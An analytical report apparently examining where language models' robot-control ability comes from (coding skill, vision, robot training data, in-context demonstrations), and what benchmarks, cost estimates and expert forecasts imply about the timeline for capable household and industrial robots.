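- A model can learn during the test itself, from demonstrations, practice or the results of its own movements.

All five could be partly true. But only learning from text would mean that verbal knowledge had turned into movement.

### Robot skill and coding skill

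Playground has compared the robot skill of language models with their coding skill. Its Robot Intelligence Index gives each system a rating, on a scale like the one for chess players. If one system's rating is d points higher than another's, then:

odds of outscoring the rival on the same benchmark = 10^(d/400)

A 400-point lead in rating means odds of 10 to 1 of outscoring the lower-rated policy, and a 200-point lead means about 3 to 1. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating of 2,051 is about 800 points above that of π0, the best policy on the index in October 2024, so its odds of outscoring π0 are about 100 to 1. The ratings don't give the odds of completing a task.

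Playground's hypothesis was that skill at coding and skill at controlling robots go together, because coding agents control robots by writing code. Across 21 language models, the rank correlation between the index rating and the average percentile on 13 coding benchmarks was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Playground then fitted a trend line to the 13 models released before October 2026 and measured how far newer models were from it. It repeated this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability, as a second predictor. The last column converts the gap from the coding trend into odds against a model exactly on that line.

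| Model | Points above the coding trend | Points above the trend for coding and general ability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 382 | 362 | 9 to 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 237 | 198 | 4 to 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 190 | 186 | 3 to 1 |

The gap is convincing for GPT-6.2 Astra, but less so for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol. Earlier models typically lie within 90 to 160 points of the line, depending on the coding benchmark, and Fable 5.2 is only a little outside that range. GPT-6.2 Sol's rating comes from a single robot benchmark.

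Comparing models from the same company gives a similar result. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a robot rating 317 points above that of GPT-6 Astra, but its average percentile in coding is only seven points higher (86 instead of 79). From Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose much more, from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Better coding alone therefore doesn't explain OpenAI's gain in robot rating.

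Playground believes that the laboratories have fine-tuned their newest models on robot tasks, but concedes that its public results cannot identify the cause of the new ability. The analysis can show that coding and general ability do not fully explain the results, but robot training is only one possible explanation for the rest. Better spatial vision or more practice at using a computer could also account for it, because coding benchmarks measure little of either.

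The size of the gap is also uncertain. Thirteen is a small number of models for fitting a trend, especially near the top, where the newest models are. Percentiles also don't show how large a lead is, since a model that wins a coding benchmark by a wide margin gets the same percentile as one that barely wins it. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon in coding may therefore be larger than it looks from their percentiles, 86 and 84.

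Even without access to the training data, Playground could add a test of spatial vision as another predictor and see whether the gap shrinks. It could also compare robots that are common in public datasets with newly built ones whose arms have unusual proportions. A model's lead would probably shrink a lot on the unusual arms if it came from robot training, and less if it came from better vision.

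### Writing programs and seeing in three dimensions

In Toropov's harder test, the program Astra wrote succeeded only a third as often as its direct steering. If Astra controlled robots well mainly because it could program, the program should have succeeded more often than direct steering. Coding practice may still have helped indirectly, because a model that has fixed thousands of programs has had a lot of practice comparing actual results with intended ones, and direct steering depends on making that comparison after every movement.

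Spatial vision is a more natural explanation. At Astra's launch, OpenAI showed 3D models Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. According to Williams, this jump in spatial reasoning made people wonder whether Astra would be good at robotics.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), emphasizes computer use most. To use a computer from screenshots, a model has to find a button, give its position, click and check the next screenshot. Direct control of a robot repeats this cycle in three dimensions, so training on screens may have prepared Astra to control robots. So far, the main evidence for this is that the two abilities improved at the same time.

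There is better evidence that vision limits what the models can do. 新智元 reports that all four models on RoboColiseum did worse when testers added noise to the images or blocked part of the view. Removing depth information lowered success at following instructions from 90% to 80%. Trained policies have a similar limit, since *VLM4VLA* found that the vision encoder was the part that most needed retraining.

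But in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Astra did no better when it could pick any point in the image and get its exact position in space than when it had only the cameras' positions and settings. It did slightly worse with these exact positions than with a full depth map, though that difference could be chance. If the difference is real, Astra benefits more from seeing the shape of the whole scene than from knowing where a few points are.

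None of these tests shows that better vision caused the improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra. To find out, researchers could give both models the exact position and shape of every object. If GPT-5.5 then did nearly as well as Astra, most of the difference would be in what they see. If it still failed, the difference would be in how they choose movements.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI began building a laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025 to collect robot data. By January 2026, the laboratory had more than quadrupled in size and had about 100 people collecting data in three shifts, according to a Business Insider investigation recounted in 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026).

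OpenAI may have bought far more data than it collected. According to a report by the investment bank Nomura, cited in 虎嗅网's *具身智能，变天了* (2026), OpenAI bought about 10 million hours of data for robot learning between September 2025 and August or September 2026. That would be about 70% of the American supply, and about 19,000 times the 523 hours of robot recordings used to train the Toyota team's baseline policy.

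The article says that Astra's ability to control robots came from these data, but its evidence shows only that OpenAI bought them, not which model trained on them. OpenAI's earlier robotics strategy favoured models that represent how the physical world works, such as those that generate video, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). The recordings may have gone into those models instead. The figure of 10 million hours also needs some caution, since the same article puts the whole industry's stock of cleaned, usable data at around a million hours. Much of what OpenAI bought may have been raw footage.

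Even so, the purchases make it hard to assume that Astra had no robot training. One percent of the purchased data would be 100,000 hours, a large robot dataset by current standards.

OpenAI's official documents reveal little about where the ability came from. The launch announcement credits "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", terms broad enough to cover almost any kind of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, has about one page on data and training out of more than 70. Anthropic's public work on the subject includes the July 2026 tests of language models on several robots, but such tests show what a model can do, not how it learned to do it.

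OpenAI's reorganisation in November fits more than one explanation. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported that the company had moved its robotics researchers to other teams as its general models began to run robots. This suggests that OpenAI was impressed by how much general training had achieved. But the researchers joined the core research group, where they can add robot data to the general models. OpenAI did not say when the move took place, so the researchers may already have worked on GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out four days after the news.

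Some people in the industry doubt that general training could have been enough. Wang Qian, who founded X Square Robot, told reporters that general intelligence from other fields was unlikely to carry over to robots, though he sells specialised models and so has an interest in this being true. Jin Ge, who heads the robotics company 灵御智能, thinks physical data also improve a language model's other abilities. If so, a laboratory might include robot recordings in its ordinary training only to improve those abilities, and the distinction between general and robot-specific training would be much less clear.

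### Practice that survives only as notes

AA-Robotics-Sim, the simulated humanoid benchmark from Artificial Analysis, lets researchers study written knowledge without knowing a model's training data. For each task, a model practices for five consecutive episodes, each in a new scene. It can write notes, code and reusable skills, and keeps only these files. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. Each attempt starts fresh with a copy of the files, so the model can benefit only from the lessons it wrote down during practice.

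GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Fable in 43 and Sol in 41. Results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Reach a goal without moving any packages | Every model succeeded every time |
| Toy piano | Play a given melody | GPT-6.2 Astra perfect; most models usually succeeded |
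| Abacus | Add a number to the one shown | GPT-6.2 Astra perfect |
| Conveyor | Fit a part fully onto a moving cart's mount | GPT-6.2 Astra perfect |
| Dishwasher | Put one dish in the rack | 5 dishes in 90 episodes, all models together |
| Laundry | Put all the laundry in the machine | No model got a single item in |

The top four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. The other 21 came from the dishwasher task, which could have contributed at most five, and four tasks not in the table: playing a checkmate on a chessboard, carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants.

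The pattern makes sense if files store some kinds of skill better than others. A program that finds the piano and locates each key will work for any melody in any room. Laundry has no fixed shape, so a position that worked in one episode may be useless in the next. The conveyor task shows that contact is not always the problem, because the part has to be fully seated. It may be easy to write a program for rigid parts that always fit together the same way, at least in a simulator.

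A model that never got a dish into the rack in practice had no working method to record in its notes. A person who knew how to operate the simulated hands might have written better notes, so the failures don't show that loading a dishwasher is impossible to put into words.

The final scores also combine what a model could do beforehand with what it learned in practice. Running the same ten scenes without the files would separate the two. Researchers could also give one model's files to another. If GPT-6.2 Astra's files brought Fable 5.2 close to 71, most of the advantage would come from the written knowledge. If they made little difference, it would come from something GPT-6.2 Astra can do but can't write down. Researchers should test the notes and the code separately, because code can contain exact positions and speeds that no ordinary description would include.

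### Learning from demonstrations during the test

A model can also use examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *RoboICL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra recordings of a robot doing the task and a record of the model's own attempt so far. Both had the same format: the images before a short movement, the movement, a report of how it went and the images afterwards.

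On 30 RoboDojo tasks, Astra's average partial-credit score rose from 26.9 out of 100 in the official test to 50.6. The best specialised policy averaged 33.7 on the same measure. Demonstrations explain only some of the improvement. The average on open-ended tasks, which had no demonstrations, also rose, from 34.4 to 54.8, so the new record-keeping and control method must have helped too.

In a direct comparison on ten tasks, with five layouts each, adding one demonstration raised the average from 45.6 to 60.6, but the effect was very uneven.

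| Task (simulated, partial credit) | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Build a tower | 16 | 100 |
| Fold clothes | 4 | 84 |
| Pack objects into a box | 16 | 36 |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0 | 0 |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 71 | 58 |
| Classify objects | 100 | 71 |

Building a tower and folding clothes account for more than the net gain, so Astra did worse on the other tasks combined. Astra could surely already describe building a tower one block at a time, so the demonstration probably helped by showing workable grasps and heights. Astra already did well on tasks where the difficulty was deciding what to do, and there the demonstration may have interfered.

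Astra's own experience mattered too. The prompt had room for 24 short stretches of movement, which Liu and colleagues divided between the demonstration and Astra's current attempt. Astra averaged 80.3 on four tasks with 12 of each, but only 60.8 with 22 from the demonstration and two from its own attempt. This is further evidence that Astra does not simply copy the demonstration.

On a real arm, the team ran five trials each of putting a peg in a hole, folding a towel and building a bridge from blocks. The average partial-credit score was 14.5 without demonstrations, 63.3 with one and 78.9 with three. Even with three demonstrations, the peg went fully into the hole in only two of five trials. Astra perfectly folded the towel used in the demonstrations, but its score fell to 40 with a larger one. It correctly identified the goal as a diagonal fold, but it seems to have followed the recorded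 motion too closely to adjust for the size.

*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of demonstration using a system called GPT-Policy. Watching a video of a person doing the task raised Astra's success at picking up a towel from 0 of 3 attempts to 2 of 3, and by the same amount for a notebook. The video contained no robot commands, so Astra had to work out the robot's movements itself. Even with the two tasks combined, a difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

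Robot videos gave a similar result for unscrewing a bottle cap. Astra failed all three trials without a demonstration, succeeded in two of three with a video, and succeeded in all three with the video and the recorded movements. The video consisted of 13 still frames, while the recording had 205 positions and commands, so the recording could fill in what happened between frames. Cheng and colleagues also tested removing and reinserting a plug. Their results table lists two successes in three trials with the recording, but their text reports none, so this result is weak evidence.

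The same video helped other models much less. In one run each with the towel, Astra completed the task, Claude Fable 5.1 got 30% of the way through, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 got 20%. That is too few runs to rank the models, but the results suggest that Astra's training had prepared it unusually well to learn from a demonstration.

In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision–Tactile–Language–Action Models* (2026), more of the learning happens before the test. Astra analyzes expert recordings, including changes in contact, and condenses them into fixed guidance for the task. It then uses this guidance, along with camera images and touch readings, to choose its movements.

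Success with demonstrations is weak evidence that text teaches movement, because the model receives recorded movements just before it acts. Without demonstrations, Astra scored low in Liu and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, and we can't tell from the score where even that limited ability came from. Cheng and colleagues likewise list "unobserved pretraining" among the reasons not to conclude from their own results that Astra had learned a new skill.

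### An experiment that would isolate text

The cleanest experiment would be to train the same model four times: with descriptions of physical tasks, with recordings of movement, with both, and with neither. The recordings would include videos of people's hands as well as robot data. The researchers would replace whatever they left out with the same amount of unrelated material. They would then connect all four models to the same robot arm, without demonstrations or notes, and measure each model's success rate.

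| | No recordings of movement | With recordings of movement |
|---|---|---|
| No descriptions of physical tasks | A | B |
| With descriptions of physical tasks | C | D |

C − A is the effect of descriptions alone, and D − B is their effect on a model that has also learned from recordings. If D − B were large and C − A were close to zero, descriptions would help a model use physical experience but could not replace it.

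This would be expensive, and small models would not be a good substitute. Even GPT-5.5 succeeded in less than 1% of attempts on RoboDojo, so four small models would probably all score zero. Researchers could instead measure how far the gripper position each model chooses is from a workable one, which would show differences before any model completed a task. Removing descriptions of physical tasks would also be difficult, because novels, repair forums and product reviews are full of them.

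Developers normally save copies of a model at several stages of training, so OpenAI could answer part of this question at little expense. It could run the same robot benchmark on copies from before and after it added computer use, and from before and after it added any robot data, then publish the scores.

Outside researchers could run a smaller version with an invented object, such as a latch that opens only if the robot presses it in by four millimetres, turns it a quarter-turn to the left and keeps pressing while it pulls. They would train one copy of an open model on many written descriptions of the latch and another on equally long descriptions of something else, then test both on the latch without showing them the descriptions. With about 100 trials per copy, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 60%.

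Researchers should also ask each copy to explain how the latch works, and record where its attempts fail. The copy that read about the latch might explain it correctly and try the steps in the right order, but still release the pressure as it turned. Reading would then have taught it which steps to take but not how to carry them out. If it kept the pressure on and opened the latch, while the other copy did not, the description alone would have improved its movement.

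## What the evidence implies for forecasts of robot capability

Forecasters have used at least three methods to predict when robots will handle most physical tasks: estimating how much data robots lack, judging from the history of robotics, and extending recent benchmark trends. Their answers range from about a year to well past 2036, partly because they are predicting different achievements. A robot may open a door once on video many years before one can do it cheaply all day, and many more years may pass before a million such robots are in people's homes.

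### Counting the missing data

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of this kind, that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The figure is plausible. If a model trains on 11 trillion words, someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 84,000 years to read them.

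The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people had collected in less than a year by steering robots remotely. At that rate:

time needed = 100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years

Goldberg doesn't expect to wait that long. He uses the figure to argue that companies should first use conventional engineering to get robots working, then learn from the data those robots collect. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages.

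The division assumes that the rate of collection never changes, and the answer depends almost entirely on that assumption.

| Rate of collection | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year | 100,000 years |
| Ambi's average (5.5 years of data per year) | About 18,000 years |
| One year of data in the first year, doubling annually | About 17 years |
| 10,000 robots recording day and night | 10 years |

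The gap may already be much smaller. OpenAI reportedly bought 10 million hours of data, or about 1,140 years, which would reduce the gap from 100,000-fold to about 90-fold. If only a million hours across the industry are clean enough to use, the gap is still nearly 900-fold.

Goldberg considers two other sources of data and finds both inadequate for now. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover precise finger movements from it. Simulators produce unlimited data, but an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

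A bigger problem with the estimate is that it assumes a robot needs as much movement data as a language model needs text. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes robots that learned to use a key, spread peanut butter and wash a greasy pan. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, and the average success rate was 52%. In the simulated humanoid tests by Artificial Analysis, language models had only five practice episodes per task.

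These small numbers exclude what the models had learned beforehand. Physical Intelligence started from a model with broad robot training. When the company gave the task data to a standard vision-language model instead, that model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average. GPT-6 Astra later completed many tasks without demonstrations, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much robot data it trained on.

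Wide use may also need far more data than a demonstration does. Holson, who devised the tasks that Physical Intelligence attempted, says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that a robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different. He estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Three such steps would increase the data needed for a single task from nine hours to 9,000, about as much as Goldberg's largest dataset. Tasks can share data, so the real total would be lower.

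Goldberg's estimate therefore doesn't work as a timetable, but it is still a useful reminder that recordings of contact are scarce, especially recordings that include force. By November 2025, Goldberg was describing the gap as a ratio of 100,000 to one, which avoids misleadingly suggesting a date (*Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the "Data Gap"*).

### Judging from the history of robotics

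Rodney Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every year. In March 2025 he added one about humanoids: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036" (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). He also predicts that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to have near people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical system.

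The table shows how he scored his main robot predictions in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Earliest date he gave | His verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (by 2040, he hopes) | Open |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Nobody has shown one |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 | Open, but he fears 2030 is too early |
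| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Right, scored early |
| Robots in service that carry packages from a van into a house | 2028 | Right, scored early |

Brooks scored the last two early because he saw no real progress towards either. He did so before GPT-6 Astra's release in September, but his scores will probably hold. They would be wrong only if, by the end of 2027, a company started selling a robot that helps people bathe and get out of bed. According to Brooks, nobody had reliably demonstrated even one such task.

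This is a good record, but "no earlier than" predictions are easier to get right than they look. Someone who had said "no earlier than 2100" would have the same score so far. Brooks admits that he was usually too optimistic, but a "no earlier than" prediction is still correct if the event happens much later. His prediction about robot hands is more informative because it gives both an earliest and a latest date.

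The 2036 prediction is harder to score because "pathetic" has no agreed threshold. Brooks allows that the dexterity of deployed robots may improve markedly by then and still be pathetic. He could make the prediction testable by naming a few tasks, such as lighting a match or finding keys in a pocket, and a maximum time for each.

His record also suggests that past experience is a better guide to how slowly products spread than to what researchers will discover. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and it did, but he "had no idea it would be LLMs".

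### Fifteen household tasks

Benjie Holson, who works at Brooks's company Robust AI, made a forecast that was much easier to test. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, published in September 2025, he set fifteen tasks and offered medals for them. He expected a robot to get through a door with a round knob by December, and one did by mid-October. He thought robots were three to ten years away from hanging up a dress shirt that had one sleeve inside out at the start and needed at least one button fastened at the end.

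Holson expected the hardest of the other tasks to take up to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, without the force sensors he had thought necessary for using a key and spreading peanut butter. Cameras close to the fingers gave the model images of the rubber fingertips bending and the knife pressing into the bread. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, his follow-up, Holson calculates that robots completed the tasks about a year and three months sooner than he expected, and he sets harder ones.

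This suggests that people who know robotics well are too pessimistic, at least about demonstrations. But the robot could take ten times as long as Holson had, and the rules required only one uncut video, so a robot that fails half the time can still win a medal.

Holson has since changed his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He didn't cut it further because products take so long to follow demonstrations. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

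His forecast for the dress shirt is still useful because it can be proven wrong. It was too pessimistic if a robot manages the task before September 2028, and too optimistic if none has by September 2035. By contrast, Goldberg said in A3's *Marketing's Paradox* that robots won't button a shirt "for a long time", which is too vague to be proven wrong. Wang Xingxing's forecast that robots may tidy a room by 2027 has a date, but he would need to specify how messy the room is and how often the robot must succeed.

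### Extending benchmark trends

Playground bases its projections on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots. The best language model now completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. If the pace since September continues for a year, Playground expects the best model to complete about nine in ten of these tasks. At the average pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter.

The two answers differ so much because small differences in the doubling time compound. Over two years, the leading system's odds of outscoring π0 on Playground's index doubled about every five months. Since September, they have doubled about every five weeks. Over a year, this gives:

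two-year pace: 2^(12/5) ≈ 5-fold

pace since September: 2^(52/5) ≈ 1,350-fold

The odds of completing a task should rise more slowly than the odds of beating a rival. Going from one in ten to nine in ten is an 81-fold rise in the odds of completion, from 1/9 to 9, and going from one in ten to a quarter is a threefold rise. Both projections roughly fit this rule:

rise in completion odds ≈ (rise in index odds)^0.6

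The same rule gives a rough answer for a third period, the year before the recent jump.

| Period used for the trend | Rise in index odds over a year | Hardest tasks completed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2026 | About 1,350-fold | About 90% |
| October 2024 to November 2026 | About 5-fold | About 25% |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 2.4-fold | About 16% (estimated from the rule) |

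The fastest trend depends on very few events. After GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, the leader's odds against π0 stayed near 20 to 1 for about two months. Then Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised them to 104 to 1 within eight days. If Playground had fitted its trend on November 8, it would have found almost no growth since GPT-6 Astra's release.

Extending the slower trends has also produced poor forecasts. The odds rose more than ninefold in the three months after August, whereas the previous year's trend implied a rise of about 25%. Trend lines work badly when progress comes in jumps, whichever period the forecaster chooses.

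Forecasts depend on what caused the jump. If it came from training general models for robot use, as Playground believes, it may reflect easy gains that won't recur, or it may be the start of a long series of improvements. Systems built specifically for robots have stayed on the slower two-year trend, so the fast pace depends on a handful of companies continuing to improve their general models.

Some evidence suggests that the recent gains extend beyond one index. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best policy now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. The previous rise, from 17% to 25%, took a year. XDOF expects models to max out its Ember-0 benchmark before long, according to 量子位. The top score there rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months, which nearly tripled the odds of success. Two more increases of that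 size at the same pace would bring the score to about 85% by late March 2027. This projection uses only two scores, and the remaining tasks may be harder.

Leaderboards can also overstate progress. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to judge policies for RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies in pairs, often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. If teams abandoned comparisons that were going badly for their own policy, its rating would rise without any improvement in the robot.

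The next few months should help show which trend predicts better. By late February 2027, the leading model's odds of beating π0 should be about 630 to 1 if the fast trend holds and 160 to 1 if the slow one does. Until then, it seems reasonable to forecast that robots will complete anywhere from 20% to 90% of the hardest tasks by late 2027, a range too wide for most planning.

### From a benchmark score to a useful product

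Completing a task in a benchmark is the first of three milestones. The second is doing the task at a useful speed and cost, and the third is wide deployment.

On RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks, the top language model takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens for each task it completes. Most of this goes on failures:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Each attempt costs about $11.50 and takes three minutes, and one in ten succeeds, so a completed task costs about $115. That would fall to $46 if a quarter of attempts succeeded, and to nearly $13 if nine in ten did, which is close to Playground's projection of about $12. It can't fall below $11.50 unless the model becomes cheaper to run or needs fewer tokens. A person paid $20 an hour earns $1 in three minutes, so even a model that never failed would cost more than ten times as much as a person who works at least as fast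 as the robot. Token prices could fall quickly, but Playground's projection doesn't depend on that.

A higher success rate can also cost more than it is worth. *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026) reports that in NVIDIA's tests, GPT-6 Astra with Codex cost about $36.40 per success, while direct control cost $1.96 and succeeded slightly less often (66.3% instead of 74.8%). Each additional success with the expensive setup therefore cost roughly $300. For most chores, using the cheaper setup and retrying after a failure would make more sense, provided the robot notices that it has failed and hasn't broken anything.

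Robots don't always have to match a person's speed. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 Epoch AI report, Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but they didn't consider this the main obstacle. A robot that works 20 hours every day works 140 hours a week, three and a half times a 40-hour week. That makes up for a threefold difference in speed but not a tenfold one. At home, a slow robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

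The survey identified handling new objects and places as the main bottleneck. Robots that pick and move warehouse goods were already in commercial use, with reliability above 99% according to roboticists interviewed for the survey. The battery maker CATL said its humanoids plugged connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. But nobody had tried using a robot to connect the cables inside a cramped PC case, and furniture assembly was still at an early research stage. General models have improved a great deal since February, so the weaker results may be out of date. The survey still shows that a specialised robot can be useful in a factory long before a general one can do the same job elsewhere.

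Wide deployment usually takes even longer. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and by August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different.

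Brooks is probably too confident here, since chatbots spread within a few years, although people already owned the phones and computers they needed to use them. A new model could improve every connected robot overnight, but the number of robots would still depend on factories. One humanoid company's chief executive, whom Brooks quotes in his scorecard, predicted that its robots would be in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Elon Musk's forecast is less ambitious. Fortune (2025) reports that he said in about 2022 that people could probably buy Tesla's Optimus humanoid "within three to five years", so he has until about 2027. His forecast would be met if Tesla sold a single robot to the public, even one that could do very little.

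### What better language models would not remove

Some limits come from the robot's hardware. Physical Intelligence's robot could not hang up a dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool. Brooks reports rapid progress with suction cups but very little with jointed hands. Holson adds that touch sensors are still worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras. AI may help engineers design better hands, but someone still has to manufacture them and make them last.

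Better models would improve reliability, but a robot with a high benchmark score can still be far less reliable than a business needs. A robot that handles 1,000 items a day makes 100 mistakes at 90% success and one at 99.9%. Going from 90% to 99.9% raises the odds of success 111-fold, compared with 81-fold for going from 10% to 90%. Even at Playground's fast pace, the improvement to 99.9% would take more than another year. People can handle some of the remaining failures. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a human operator helps.

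Safety is harder to solve with software alone. Industrial robots have an emergency button that cuts power to the motors, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. Staying upright can also require sudden, forceful leg movements. Making humanoids lighter reduces the danger, but they can't then support an elderly person's weight, which is one of the main jobs people want them for. Holson prefers arms on a wheeled base, which would make a robot safer sooner because it doesn't have to balance. However, Brooks's test of getting around almost any US home includes steps.

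## What a model's answers can show about its physical ability

Asking a model questions is much cheaper than connecting it to a robot, so evaluators often have only its answers as evidence. If a model correctly explains how to insert a plug, they want to know whether it could insert one itself, or help a person who had never done it.

### Two links between answers and ability

We can infer that a model can do a physical task from its answers about the task only if two conditions hold. First, models that give better answers must also do better at the task itself. Second, the physical test must match the conditions of use, including the robot, the software around the model, the time available and the skill of any person involved.

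Weaknesses in the two links compound. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.8 with its test performance, and test performance correlates at 0.8 with performance in use. If the answers add no information about performance in use beyond what the test provides, the correlation between answers and performance in use is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The answers account for about 41% (0.64²) of the variation between models in performance in use.

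Some written tests seem to predict robot performance better than others. Coding scores closely matched Playground's robot ratings, but question-answering scores in *VLM4VLA* predicted robot performance in only one of three simulators. Perhaps coding tests are better predictors because the model has to produce something that works, not just recognise a correct statement.

Even a perfect correlation between question scores and physical performance would only rank the models. If no model can insert a plug, the one that explains it best can't either. Estimating a model's success rate from its question score requires physical test results from models with similar question scores. No such results can exist yet for a new model that scores higher than all earlier ones.

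Low scores on verbal questions can also understate a model's physical ability. PaliGemma could not answer colour questions in words, but π0, the robot policy built from it, usually chose the right colour.

### A household robot without hands

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs (2025) had language models control a small wheeled robot to deliver butter. The robot had cameras, a laser distance sensor and ready-made software for mapping and avoiding obstacles. The model could drive and turn the robot, take photographs, look at the map, send the robot to a point on it and exchange messages with people. The robot had no arm, so failures could not come from poor grasping.

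The team tested each model five times on each of six tasks. For comparison, three people steered the robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. The table shows the three best of the six models.

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 100% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
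| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 67% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Split a long route into moves of at most 4 metres | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 95% | 40% | 37% | 30% |

None of the six models detected that the recipient was missing in any of their 30 combined runs. All of them could presumably have correctly answered a written question about what a delivery robot should do when nobody is there. But the question would have to mention that the room is empty, which was the difficult thing to detect.

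One model drove the robot down the stairs and began to avoid stairs only after the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. Models also sometimes recognized that stairs were dangerous and tried to warn people by moving closer to take a picture, but drove off the edge because they controlled the robot so poorly.

Some of the physical scores are also misleading. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on the long route to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, through walls, and these failed attempts sometimes moved the robot around the corner. In one attempt to identify the butter, Opus 4.1 suspected the right bag, turned to get a better look, lost track of where it was and gave no answer. This counted as a failure, although the model had more or less worked out where the butter was.

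Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had extra training in reasoning about the physical world, succeeded in 8 of 30 runs (27%), while the general Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 (40%). The researchers conclude that the extra training did not help. The evidence is weak, because the difference is only four runs and the specialised model may have started from a smaller version of Gemini.

Andon Labs doesn't seem to have published a rerun with 2026 models, so the scores are for models from before GPT-6 Astra. The 40% is not a good estimate of how current models would do.

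### What the interface can hide

A model that does badly with one set of controls may do much better with another, so testing it with only one set may underestimate its ability. In their July 2026 tests, Berman and colleagues gave some models a cursor, a small red X they could move around the gripper camera's image to find out which object was there and how far away it was. With the cursor, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ten simulated tabletop tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

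More information did not always help. Depth maps of the whole scene made little difference, even though they also contained the distances. For a simulated four-legged robot, a compass reading helped every model more consistently than extra pictures did.

The interface can also change which model looks best. The researchers invented a pinball-like game because models might already know the solutions to standard control problems, which are common in training data. GPT-5.4 did relatively poorly when it controlled the game directly or wrote a program for it. But when the models had to train a separate controller by trial and error, only GPT-5.4 consistently produced a good one.

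A test can also overstate a model's ability. The simulator paused while the models chose each action, because controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 decisions a second and the models made fewer than one. On a real four-legged robot, every model failed to complete a loop of the office corridors. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the glass, a mistake that a simulator without reflections would not have revealed.

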